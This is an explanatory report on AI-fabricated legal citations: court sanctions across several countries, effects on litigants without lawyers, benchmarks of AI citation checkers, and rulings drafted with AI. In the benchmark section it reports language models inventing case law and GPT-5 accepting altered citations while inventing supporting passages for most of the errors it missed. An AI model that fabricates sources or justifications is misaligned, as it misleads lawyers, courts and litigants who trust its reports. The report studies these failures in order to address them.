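Rule 11, the signature rule for federal trial courts, does not apply to appeals or discovery. Federal appeals courts can instead use Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure to make the losing side pay damages and up to double costs for a frivolous appeal, and Rule 46 to discipline or suspend lawyers who practise before them. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1927, any federal court can make a lawyer pay the extra costs of unreasonably and vexatiously dragging out a case.

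Courts also have inherent power to punish abuse of their own proceedings, which does not come from any rule or statute. It covers conduct that the written rules miss, but a judge who uses it generally has to find bad faith or something equivalent. All of these powers concern a particular case or a particular court. A state's highest court, however, usually controls lawyers' licences through bar discipline. It can stop a lawyer from practising altogether, and it can take into account everything else the lawyer has done.

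### From $5,000 to $110,000

For two years after *Mata*, severe penalties were usually fines of a few thousand dollars. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco went further in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama. Lawyers at Butler Snow, a firm of several hundred attorneys, had filed two motions containing citations that ChatGPT had invented. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions like these, so Manasco relied on her inherent power to impose sanctions. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case, referred them to the state bar, and ordered them to show her ruling to their other clients and to the judges in their other cases. She wrote that there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents.

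The largest sum that Vaquill found imposed on an American lawyer was $110,204.38 in penalties and fees, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon. The judge issued the orders in December 2025 and March 2026. After the fake cases were discovered, the lawyer deleted them but kept the statements of law they had been cited to support. The judge ruled that this was not a correction and called it a coverup.

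Also in March 2026, the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v. City of Athens* and ordered them to pay the other side's fees for the appeal. They had disputed the court's authority to question them and had not explained how they prepared their briefs. In June the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, fined the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and required their firm to file certifications for two years. The same month another judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*).

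These orders are among the most severe. Of the 587 entries for lawyers, Vaquill found a sum of money in only 158, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, counted at least $145,000 in American sanctions in the first quarter of 2026, about three quarters of it from the Oregon case. Severity also depends on which judges hear the case. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit appeal in which the majority responded to a creditor's error-filled brief with a reminder to "exercise care and diligence", while Judge Hamilton, dissenting, would have imposed sanctions like those in the court's other recent AI cases.

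Law firms sometimes have to pay too. In late 2025 a Cook County court in Illinois ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500 over a brief with fourteen misrepresented legal propositions, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Making the firm pay, and not only the lawyer, gives partners a reason to check their colleagues' work.

Ohio's Supreme Court went further on November 24, 2026, when it suspended the Cleveland lawyer Arleesha Wilson indefinitely. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), Wilson cited four invented cases in a brief against the city of Cleveland. The city pointed them out about two weeks later. A federal judge told her to produce the cases, and she filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. Summoned to a hearing, she offered three other cases with similar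 names or from other courts and years. She did not admit that she had used AI and could not find the four cases until the judge asked her directly.

The federal court fined her $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026. The disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, one of which had led to a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. The fake citations and her evasions about them were part of a longer record of neglect and false statements, so her suspension doesn't show the usual penalty for citing four fake cases.

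### What candour is worth

In all of these cases the lawyer's conduct after the discovery counted heavily. Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases in *After the Hallucination* and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline, while candour, delay, concealment and blame-shifting often decide how severe the consequences become. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (February 2026) the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit made the same point in *Lnu*, where the lawyers had moved to correct their brief but did not mention AI or apologise. It told lawyers who learn of an error to alert the court and the other side immediately "and disclose its source".

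When a lawyer admits the error matters as much as whether he admits it. Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill in November 2023 for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve. Crabill had discovered the false citations before a hearing, kept quiet, and then blamed a legal intern. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts a New York foreclosure appeal in which the defendant's lawyer first cited six invented cases. After the plaintiff's lawyers exposed them, he called them formatting errors and cited more. In his reply brief, he acknowledged "a serious error" but included further fabrications, bringing the total to 23.

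A partial correction can look like concealment even when the lawyer does not intend it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes *Leiske v. Kidd* (November 2026), a Delaware case in which a lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases, as the Oregon lawyer had kept his unsupported statements of law. Correcting the filing would have required reading the decisions and rewriting the argument, which would have taken longer. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

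Courts have a practical reason to be lenient with lawyers who promptly admit to citing a fabricated case, because the admission saves the judge and the opposing side the work of proving that the case does not exist. But leniency may also weaken deterrence, because a lawyer who files unchecked work knows that a prompt apology will probably keep the penalty low if anyone notices.

### England and Israel

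The leading English decision is *Ayinde v Haringey*, which the High Court decided in June 2025 together with a second case, *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a housing claim against a London council, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor submitted it to the court without checking it.

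American judges mostly fine lawyers, while the English court referred the lawyers to their professional regulators. It also listed other options, from public admonishment and costs orders to contempt of court and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. The judges found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but decided not to begin them. They also wrote that guidance to lawyers was not enough by itself, and called on heads of barristers' chambers and managing partners of law firms to take practical steps.

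Cases continued after the warning, and Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, recorded the hundredth British one in October 2026. His list includes suspected cases, and Charlotin's 1,492 American entries come from a much larger legal system, so comparing the two totals reveals little about which country's lawyers are more careful.

Israeli courts have used both rebukes and small fines. The High Court rebuked a lawyer who relied on hallucinated material, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), and Charlotin lists a 1,000-shekel fine that a magistrate imposed in April 2026 over one invented case. Courts outside the United States were also among the first to face the problem. Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer in April 2023, two months before the *Mata* sanctions, for a submission he wrote partly with ChatGPT.

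### People without lawyers

Self-represented litigants make up most of the American entries, but fabricated citations are only a small part of how language models affect them. About three quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98 percent of tenants had no lawyer. People without lawyers have to work out which court can hear their case, which facts matter and how to write them down in a form a judge will accept. A chatbot can explain all this at any hour for little or nothing, and may tell people about rights they did not know they had.

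According to the same paper, this help is weakest where people need it most. Developers usually test models on legal questions that experts have tidied up, whereas a real litigant may bury the important fact or leave it out. In one experiment the paper cites, models silently supplied missing facts 41 percent of the time instead of asking for them. A frightened tenant may miss a wrong assumption that a lawyer would probably notice.

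Filing figures suggest that many people now use AI to sue without a lawyer. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, involved someone without a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share rose from 11.4 percent in fiscal year 2023 to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from plaintiffs, whose cases almost doubled from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167. Cases brought by lawyers did not fall, so most of the new plaintiffs seem to be people who would otherwise not have sued. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where the main task is to state the facts clearly, and was nearly absent in patent and securities cases.

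Neither that study nor *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) can prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, leaving no comparison group. The timing and pattern still make AI the most likely explanation. Cohen-Sasson's analysis of 2.8 million filings shows a trend that accelerated after ChatGPT's release rather than a single jump, as one would expect while a new tool spreads. The evidence for state courts is thinner. Their civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes, and court researchers told Law360, in *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, that they did not know whether AI was responsible. The share of people without lawyers in federal courts had not yet changed in 2023, which suggests that the increase in state filings had another cause.

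Cohen-Sasson compared self-represented complaints whose wording resembled AI drafting with others filed in the same period. The flagged complaints cited more law and more often came from first-time filers, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, against 53.6 percent of the rest, and the people who filed them won no more often. This does not show that AI harmed anyone's case, because people may have used it to bring weak claims that they would once have abandoned. Recent cases that have already ended also tend to be the ones that judges dismissed quickly, so a group with more recent filings will have a higher dismissal rate for that reason alone.

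The burden on the courts is clearer. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases took about as long to finish as before, but by mid-2025 each generated 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. Each entry is a motion, response or order that somebody has to handle. Because the number of cases also rose, total entries per court were 158 percent above their level before ChatGPT. Opposing parties, some of whom also have little money, bear part of this burden.

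Judges mostly treat self-represented litigants' errors gently. The Supreme Court has long required federal courts to read their filings generously. Of the 28 self-represented litigants among the fifty newest entries in Charlotin's database in May 2026, sixteen received a warning and none had to pay anything. TechRound, a business news site, has counted at least 24 fines against self-represented litigants since mid-2023, including one of $1,500 in Illinois. Half of the 18 lawyers in the same fifty entries were ordered to pay money.

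For someone without a lawyer, losing the argument is often the heavier penalty. An Iowa appeals court treated issues as waived because the litigant had cited no valid authority for them, and a tribunal in British Columbia ignored an argument that rested on an invented case. Some judges give second chances. In a case that Thomson Reuters describes, a court offered a defendant a chance to fix her filing, then ruled against her after she insisted that the court had "wrongly assumed" AI use.

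### Have penalties worked?

Several judges have concluded that small fines do not deter fabricated citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* quotes a court that in February 2025 called lesser sanctions "insufficient to deter" such filings, and Manasco reasoned the same way five months later. Both relied on the rising number of cases, which can rise even if penalties make people more careful, because more people are using AI. AI-written text appeared in 1 percent of sampled federal complaints in 2023 and 18 percent in early 2026. If each user had become half as likely to file a fake citation over that period, the total would still have grown about ninefold.

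People have also become better at finding and reporting false citations. After *Mata*, opposing lawyers had a reason to look up every unfamiliar case, and judges had a model for writing about fabricated ones. Charlotin gets referrals from readers and now uses software to extract and tag decisions, so he probably finds a larger share of rulings than he did in 2025.

Because judges fine lawyers and mostly warn everyone else, self-represented litigants offer a rough comparison group. When Pfefferkorn downloaded the database in October 2025, it had 114 American cases involving lawyers and 160 involving self-represented litigants, so the lawyers' share was 42 percent. Over the next twelve months, while courts imposed the Oregon, *Whiting* and *Lnu* penalties, the database gained about 473 cases involving lawyers and 725 involving self-represented litigants, and the lawyers' share of these new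 cases was 39 percent. A strong deterrent effect should have lowered the share much more. The test is crude, because lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public did and some of the added cases are older, but it provides no evidence that heavier penalties changed lawyers' behaviour much.

One reason may be that penalties work best on people who know they are taking a risk. Many of the lawyers believed their citations were real, and some had never heard that a chatbot could invent a case. Pfefferkorn expects that some lawyers would still file unchecked work even if every court made them certify that they understood the danger. Even the lawyer in *Leiske*, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, got into trouble.

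New cases began to fall in 2026 just after the record penalties of March, so deterrence could have contributed. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, an explanation that also applies to self-represented litigants, who had little reason to fear a fine. Separate quarterly counts of lawyers' and self-represented litigants' cases for 2026 would help distinguish the two causes. If penalties are working, lawyers' cases should be falling faster.

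Part of the fall may also come from a change in the kind of errors. Better models invent fewer cases, but a brief that misstates real decisions may pass unnoticed and never enter the database. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the size of the punishment. A $110,000 order in Oregon does little to raise that likelihood for a lawyer elsewhere whose citations nobody will read.

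## Can software check citations for courts?

A court could catch more false citations by running software on every brief it receives. Companies already sell citation checkers to lawyers, and the ABA Journal lists several, including Clearbrief, which works inside Microsoft Word. Whether a court could rely on one depends on which errors it catches and how often it flags correct citations.

### What a checker has to do

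Software can catch an invented case by looking up its reference in a database. Free Law Project, the non-profit that runs CourtListener, offers a free service for this (*Citation Lookup API*, 2024). The lookup also returns the name of the case at that reference, so the software can compare it with the name in the brief. This comparison can go wrong because lawyers abbreviate names. In a test for LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a free checker marked a real case invalid because the brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" and the database had the name in full. The reviewer did not mind, preferring a tool that errs on the side of caution. The checker did not cover statutes or articles.

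Software needs the text of the decision to detect the other three types of error. A search for quoted words has to allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers legitimately insert, and checking a pinpoint citation requires the official page numbers. To check a holding, the software has to separate what the court decided from what a party argued or a dissenting judge wrote.

Lawyers also need to know whether a later court has overruled the decision. Products called citators check this, and the best known belong to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The legal software company Filevine now sells a citator with a brief checker. LegalTech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepards and KeyCite With Its Own AI Case Law* (2026) reports the Filevine chief executive's claim that they match or beat the leading products. Because he is selling them, independent tests would be better evidence.

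### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues built such a test, called LePhantomCite, and published it in June 2026. It has 1,300 short passages. The researchers took 1,000 from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are summaries of holdings that language models wrote for an earlier study, and all but 42 of these are wrong. About a quarter of all the citations in the test contain an error.

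Some of the planted errors are unrealistic. The researchers created false quotations by replacing a word or two with synonyms, which is subtler than much of what chatbots invent. They created non-existent cases by citing law report series that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". These fakes are easier to spot than *Varghese*, whose reference pointed to a real volume.

The checker is an agent, meaning a language model that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. It can look up a reference in CourtListener, search CourtListener or the web by keyword, open a decision, search within it, read selected lines, take notes or stop to reason. It also records every citation, quotation and holding in the passage, marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates this record after each action. The researchers added the record because an earlier design lost track of its conclusions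 during long searches. The agent can take up to 30 steps per passage.

In one run, GPT-5 looked up "2006 WL 644442", a Westlaw number for *Walters v. Benedict College*, and found nothing on CourtListener. A web search then found a federal court document that cited the same number, and the agent eventually, and rightly, marked the citation as correct. But a citation can appear in a genuine court document without being real. The invented *Varghese* citation does, because judges have written about it.

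The researchers ran the agent with five models. They also tested Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which uses its own search method. Recall is the share of planted errors that a checker found, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Recall: name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
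| Recall: wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Recall: false quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Recall: misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| Recall: all errors | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

GPT-5 found the most errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code's flags were right about three times in four, but it missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 found far more errors when it could search than it did without any tools, when it found only 58.2 percent. It was also more thorough than Qwen3-8B, the weakest model. It spent 37 percent of its actions searching inside decisions it had already opened, while Qwen3-8B spent 15 percent on this and nearly half on looking up references.

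Many of GPT-5's misses had little to do with legal understanding. It ran out of steps before reaching 37 percent of the errors it missed. Another 31 percent came from failures such as stopping early, overlooking part of the passage or answering in the wrong format. In 40 percent of the passages it repeated a lookup it had already made, often after a dead end. These problems would probably be worse in a full brief, since the median passage has two citations and the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. Conventional software that went through the citations one at a time and used a language model only to judge the holdings should avoid many of these problems.

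Some correct flags point to human slips rather than fabrications. One that GPT-5 caught was a reference to volume 216 for a case in volume 276.

### Newer models with the text in front of them

Two other studies from 2026 gave models the text of the cited source, so the models only had to judge whether it supported the claim, not find it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models full decisions of New York's highest court and asked whether each decision supported a one-line claim about it. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97 percent of the time. Overall, the seven models wrongly accepted 4.3 percent of claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4 percent of claims that it did not address.

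Models made some of these mistakes by relying on general legal knowledge. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but most models accepted the claim because that section covers this offense. The study counts their answer as an error, but many lawyers would also accept the description, so the test is sometimes stricter than legal practice.

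Software has much more trouble detecting a wrong page number than a wrong case. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered some real citations from court opinions and briefs. Models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 93 to 100 percent of the citations he had replaced with an unrelated case. When he changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61 percent in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. Three legal analysts agreed with his labels only 84 to 88 percent of the time, so even a perfect checker would have scored below 100 percent.

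In one example, a court had quoted a ruling about a Donald Trump casino, and Verma moved the citation to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the new citation and attributed to the page a sentence that was not there. It invented a justification like this for about two thirds of the errors it missed, so a lawyer who reads its explanation without opening the page will be misled. A wrong page number is a mild error, but the models accepted these pages because they were on the right subject, and a misstated holding can look convincing for the same reason.

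When GPT-5 accepted an altered citation that included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92 percent of the time. A simple text search would have exposed most of these errors. Telling the models to check more strictly helped less, because they also flagged more correct citations. On court opinions, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78 percent of the wrong pages under the stricter instructions, up from 59 percent, but its false alarms rose from 12 to 36 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms, about 4 percent, but also caught the fewest wrong pages. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

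### Gaps in the free databases

Better models cannot find records that are missing from the databases they search. American court decisions are in the public domain, but PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. Liu and colleagues extracted about 28,000 different citations from the briefs they studied, and CourtListener could not match about a tenth of them. Most of the unmatched citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. CourtListener may hold some of these decisions but not the publisher's numbers for them.

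The test passages contained 132 genuine citations of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 percent of them as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and Claude Code 10.9 percent. The weaker models treated a missing record as proof that a citation was fake. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations from other sources and left 33 undecided, which is the right result when the evidence is insufficient. Claude Code often searched for the decision itself instead of its number. That search can confirm that the case exists, but not that the number in the brief is correct.

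Missing page numbers explain much of the poor performance on pinpoint citations. About a fifth of the decisions the agents opened had no usable text or no page numbers, because official pagination comes from commercial publishers. CourtListener also does not show whether a decision is still good law. Free Law Project (2025) has been testing whether AI can recognise when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another, starting from 149 known examples.

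In Canada, where CanLII is nearly complete, a failed search is much stronger evidence that a case is fake. But when Princeton CITP wrote about citation checking in 2026, CanLII did not allow automated agents, so a litigant could check a case there by hand but not with an open-source checker. American courts could get around gaps in both coverage and automated access by requiring filers to supply copies of the decisions they cite.

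### What a flag means to a law clerk

Suppose a brief has 100 citations, two of them fake, and a checker catches 80 percent of fakes but also flags 5 percent of genuine citations. On average it will flag 1.6 fakes and 4.9 genuine citations, so only about a quarter of its flags will be correct.

If each citation takes ten minutes to look up, a law clerk who checks six or seven instead of 100 still spends about an hour on the job instead of nearly 17. But the clerk should treat a flag only as a reason to look up the case, since three in four flagged cases would be real. The number of flags is also a poor way to tell who has filed a bad brief, because a brief of the same length with no fakes would get five flags on average, compared with 6.5 for the one with two fakes.

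An unflagged citation can still be fake. If the checker's misses are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that it misses at least one of the two fakes.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common fakes are. If 25 of the 100 citations were wrong, about the rate in LePhantomCite, the same checker would flag 20 bad citations and fewer than four good ones, and 84 percent of its flags would be right. Precision is therefore higher on a benchmark full of planted errors than a court should expect on ordinary briefs. GPT-5's precision of 40.8 percent would probably be lower in practice.

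Princeton CITP suggests that courts screen documents at or before filing. If filers see the flags first, a lawyer with a copy of the cited decision can quickly clear up a false alarm. A self-represented litigant with no access to Westlaw may be unable to, so a clerk with access should look up the case before anyone accuses the litigant of citing a fake one.

### Would a second model help?

A checker may also have to recognise that none of the authorities it has found is right. Demir tested this in October 2026 with 5,314 passages from court opinions. Each passage cited a case, with the court's summary of the holding left blank, and the models had to choose the right summary from five. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case, and he let the models answer "none".

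Six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of these 1,670 passages. In a pilot, Demir also had GPT-6 Luna rate its confidence in its answers, and the ratings averaged 91 percent for its wrong choices. Rejecting every answer rated below 90 percent still reduced wrong choices about as much as letting a second model veto answers did. But a user has to test the model on passages with known answers to find a threshold that works.

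Demir also tested four decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, chose a wrong holding least often, in 30 percent of the passages without a right one. The other three decision models did so in 41 to 61 percent, more often than the best generative model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Jev also answered "none" in 26 percent of the passages where the right holding was available, while every generative model did so in fewer than 8 percent.

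Combining two models worked better than relying on the most cautious one. On its own, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of all passages. Demir cut this to 9.4 percent by accepting Gemini's answer only when Perplexity's decision model chose the same option and sending the other passages to a person. This works because the two models often make different mistakes, so they often disagree when one is wrong. The extra model added about 1 percent to the cost of running the software.

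Needless reviews, where a person had to check a passage even though the right holding was available, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. Avoiding each wrong citation therefore took about one extra lookup, which is worthwhile for a lawyer facing sanctions. Demir calculated that if a wrong citation is ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person. The software then saves much less work.

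Demir's models were given only the passage and the options, not the cited decision. A second model should also help when the decision's text is available, since at least one of the seven models that Demir and Canbaz tested was right on all but eight of the 3,396 claims about New York decisions.

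## What happens when a court's own ruling is machine-drafted?

Some judges, or their staff, now draft rulings with language models, which can invent citations. A judge can look up a false citation in a lawyer's brief and ignore it, but a false citation in a ruling is already part of an order that the parties must obey unless a court withdraws or overturns it. In common-law systems the ruling may also become precedent, so the mistake can affect people who had nothing to do with the case. Judges generally owe the parties reasons, and if a judge relied on invented law, the losing party has not received a real explanation of the decision.

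### Two drafts that skipped review

In October 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, asked two federal judges whether AI had caused the errors in rulings they had withdrawn that summer. He argued in the committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people. Both judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI.

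On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without telling anyone, although both he and the law school had forbidden it. His staff normally put every draft opinion through several rounds of review, including citation-checking software, but this early draft went onto the court's public docket without that review. CorMedix's lawyer pointed out errors in the opinion in a July 22 letter that did not mention AI, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. Neals withdrew the opinion and issued a corrected one with the same result in late August. He has since put his ban on AI, which he used to give staff verbally, in writing.

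The other was Henry Wingate of Mississippi, who on July 20, 2025 had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to summarise the docket, and that this draft also did not go through review. According to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, the resulting order listed as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties. It attributed to the state law four phrases that are not in it, and cited sworn declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

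The state's lawyers reported the errors within two days, and Wingate replaced the order. He called the mistakes "clerical" and later said he meant unchecked facts, not faulty legal reasoning. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff attach copies of all cited cases printed from Westlaw.

Both judges blamed a missed review. That may explain the first versions, but Wingate's replacement order still cited a nonexistent decision of the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court. The news outlet Mississippi Today had publicly questioned the citation in July 2025, but Wingate did not mention it in his October letter to the courts' administrators. On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated an injunction he had granted later in the case and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. Judge Jerry Smith's majority opinion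 cited "extraordinarily grave errors", including the invented case, and what he considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. The court imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the Mississippi law is constitutional, which left that question open fifteen months after the first order.

Wingate also refused to restore the original order to the docket. Smith wrote that the appeals court was "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. Neals kept his first opinion off the public docket too, and he and Wingate both said they did not want people, including litigants without lawyers, to cite a flawed ruling. That worry is reasonable, but the judge in *Mata* addressed it by stamping the invented *Varghese* decision with a watermark forbidding citation. A withdrawn ruling marked the same way would stay public as evidence of what went wrong.

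### How an invented case can come back as a real one

When a judge's ruling cites an invented case, later lawyers and courts can cite that ruling, and anyone who checks their reference will find a real judgment. This began to happen in an Indian insolvency dispute that ended with the Supreme Court of India's decision in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026).

In August 2024 the National Company Law Tribunal, which handles corporate insolvency, opened proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, a company that had guaranteed another firm's bank loans. Essel argued that a corporate restructuring had ended the guarantee. The tribunal disagreed and cited six Supreme Court decisions. Three had references that do not exist, and a fourth had a reference that belongs to a different case. The other two were real cases, but the paragraphs the tribunal quoted from them and from the fourth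 are not in the law reports.

A year later the appeal tribunal upheld the order, mainly because a clause kept the guarantee in force after a merger. But in describing the first tribunal's reasoning, it also listed the six decisions as rulings of the country's highest court. Nobody had checked them in the meantime. The bank told the Supreme Court that its lawyers had never cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The other side can look up a case that a lawyer cites before the judge rules, but if a tribunal finds a case itself, the parties may not see it until they read the decision.

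On July 2, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside both orders and sent the bank's application back for a new hearing, without deciding whether the guarantee was still in force. It declared that a ruling based on fake precedent is "no decision in the eyes of the law", and that courts must set such rulings aside even if the fake material had no effect on the outcome.

The Wire's *Fake AI Cases Entered an NCLT Insolvency Order* criticises what the judges did next. They told the Bar Council of India to work out how to discipline lawyers who cite hallucinated cases, although no lawyer had cited these. At a hearing in May, the judges had said a committee was already examining the matter on the court's administrative side, but in the judgment they did not name the committee, report any findings, or identify who had used AI or which tool.

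The same judges had earlier taken up an order in which an Andhra Pradesh trial court relied on non-existent judgments. They were concerned about how the court reached its decision, not about the decision itself, according to Telangana Today (2026).

India's rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations, but it burdens parties who did nothing wrong. The bank's 2023 application had to start again in July 2026. The rule would also undo a sound judgment because of one false footnote.

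### When the winning side writes the order

Many American judges ask the winning side's lawyers to draft the order, then sign it with or without changes. This saves time in courts with few staff, and the lawyers know the case. Appeals judges have long been uneasy about the practice. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court criticised trial judges who copy the winner's proposed findings word for word, but held that such findings still count as the judge's own. The losing side in that case had been able to respond to the draft.

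In Georgia, a prosecutor's AI-drafted order introduced false citations into a murder case. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence, had asked a Clayton County court for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI software to write the state's briefs against the request and a proposed order denying it, and did not verify the citations. The order that the trial judge issued in September 2025 contained at least nine citations to cases that do not exist or do not support the point made, according to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026).

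The justices found the false citations themselves. At oral argument in March 2026, the chief justice asked Leslie whether they had been in her draft of the order. She said she did not believe so and that the order had been revised, but the trial judge had signed it as drafted, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). Leslie then admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI, and identified twelve more cases in her trial court briefs that did not support her arguments.

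Judges know that a party's draft favours that party, and they can allow for this because they have heard the other side. Invented law is harder to allow for. Leslie used AI for the briefs and the order, and the same false cases appeared in both. To catch them, the judge would have had to look the cases up, because the order matched the state's brief.

In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court vacated the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one that neither side had drafted. Payne's conviction stands in the meantime. The justices also suspended Leslie from practising before them for six months, and urged trial judges to review proposed orders knowing that AI may have written them. By the end of July a judge in neighbouring Fulton County had issued a *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026), which covers proposed orders as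 well as briefs.

### An award with no real law behind it

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties choose, and courts generally cannot overturn their awards for legal mistakes. In April 2026, a Quebec judge nevertheless annulled an award drafted with AI, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (Sheehan, 2026). This seems to be the first time a court has annulled such an award, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

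A care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from the public health service for a period when it had beds ready but no residents. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the parties' agreement allowed 90 days to give notice of a dispute, and the care home gave notice almost three years after the health service's final refusal. He cited an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award in support, but none of them exist, and the references for the court decisions lead to unrelated cases.

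The arbitrator's result may well have been correct. The care home also argued that the short deadline was illegal, and Sheehan rejected this, citing a real decision in which Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. But he annulled the award because he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated the decision to a machine. The parties had agreed to choose a person from a list of ten, and they were entitled to that person's decision.

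Sheehan had no record of what the arbitrator typed into any AI tool. He inferred the delegation from the fact that every legal source the arbitrator relied on was fictitious. But an arbitrator who had already reached his own decision, and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it, could have produced the same award. Schwartz used ChatGPT in much this way in *Mata*. Sheehan also argued, without relying on this inference, that the false authorities were central to the award, so checking them might have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

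Unlike the Indian judges, Sheehan allowed for exceptions. He wrote that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue, and that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a decision that contained no legal error. This approach spares the parties a second hearing over a trivial mistake, but a court that follows it has to guess how much the false citations influenced the decision.

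### Should judges write their own reasons?

Sheehan cited the Court of Appeal's remark that judges often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to write down reasons for it. The Supreme Court of Canada made a similar point in *Baker*, a 1999 immigration case. A judge who asks a model to justify her first impression will probably get a fluent justification and may never run into the difficulty that would have changed her mind. Sheehan also quoted the legal scholar Richard Re, who writes that people often expect the court itself to justify its decision, even when someone else could supply a good justification. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, by the lawyer Blake (2026), likewise opposes using AI for this part of a judge's work.

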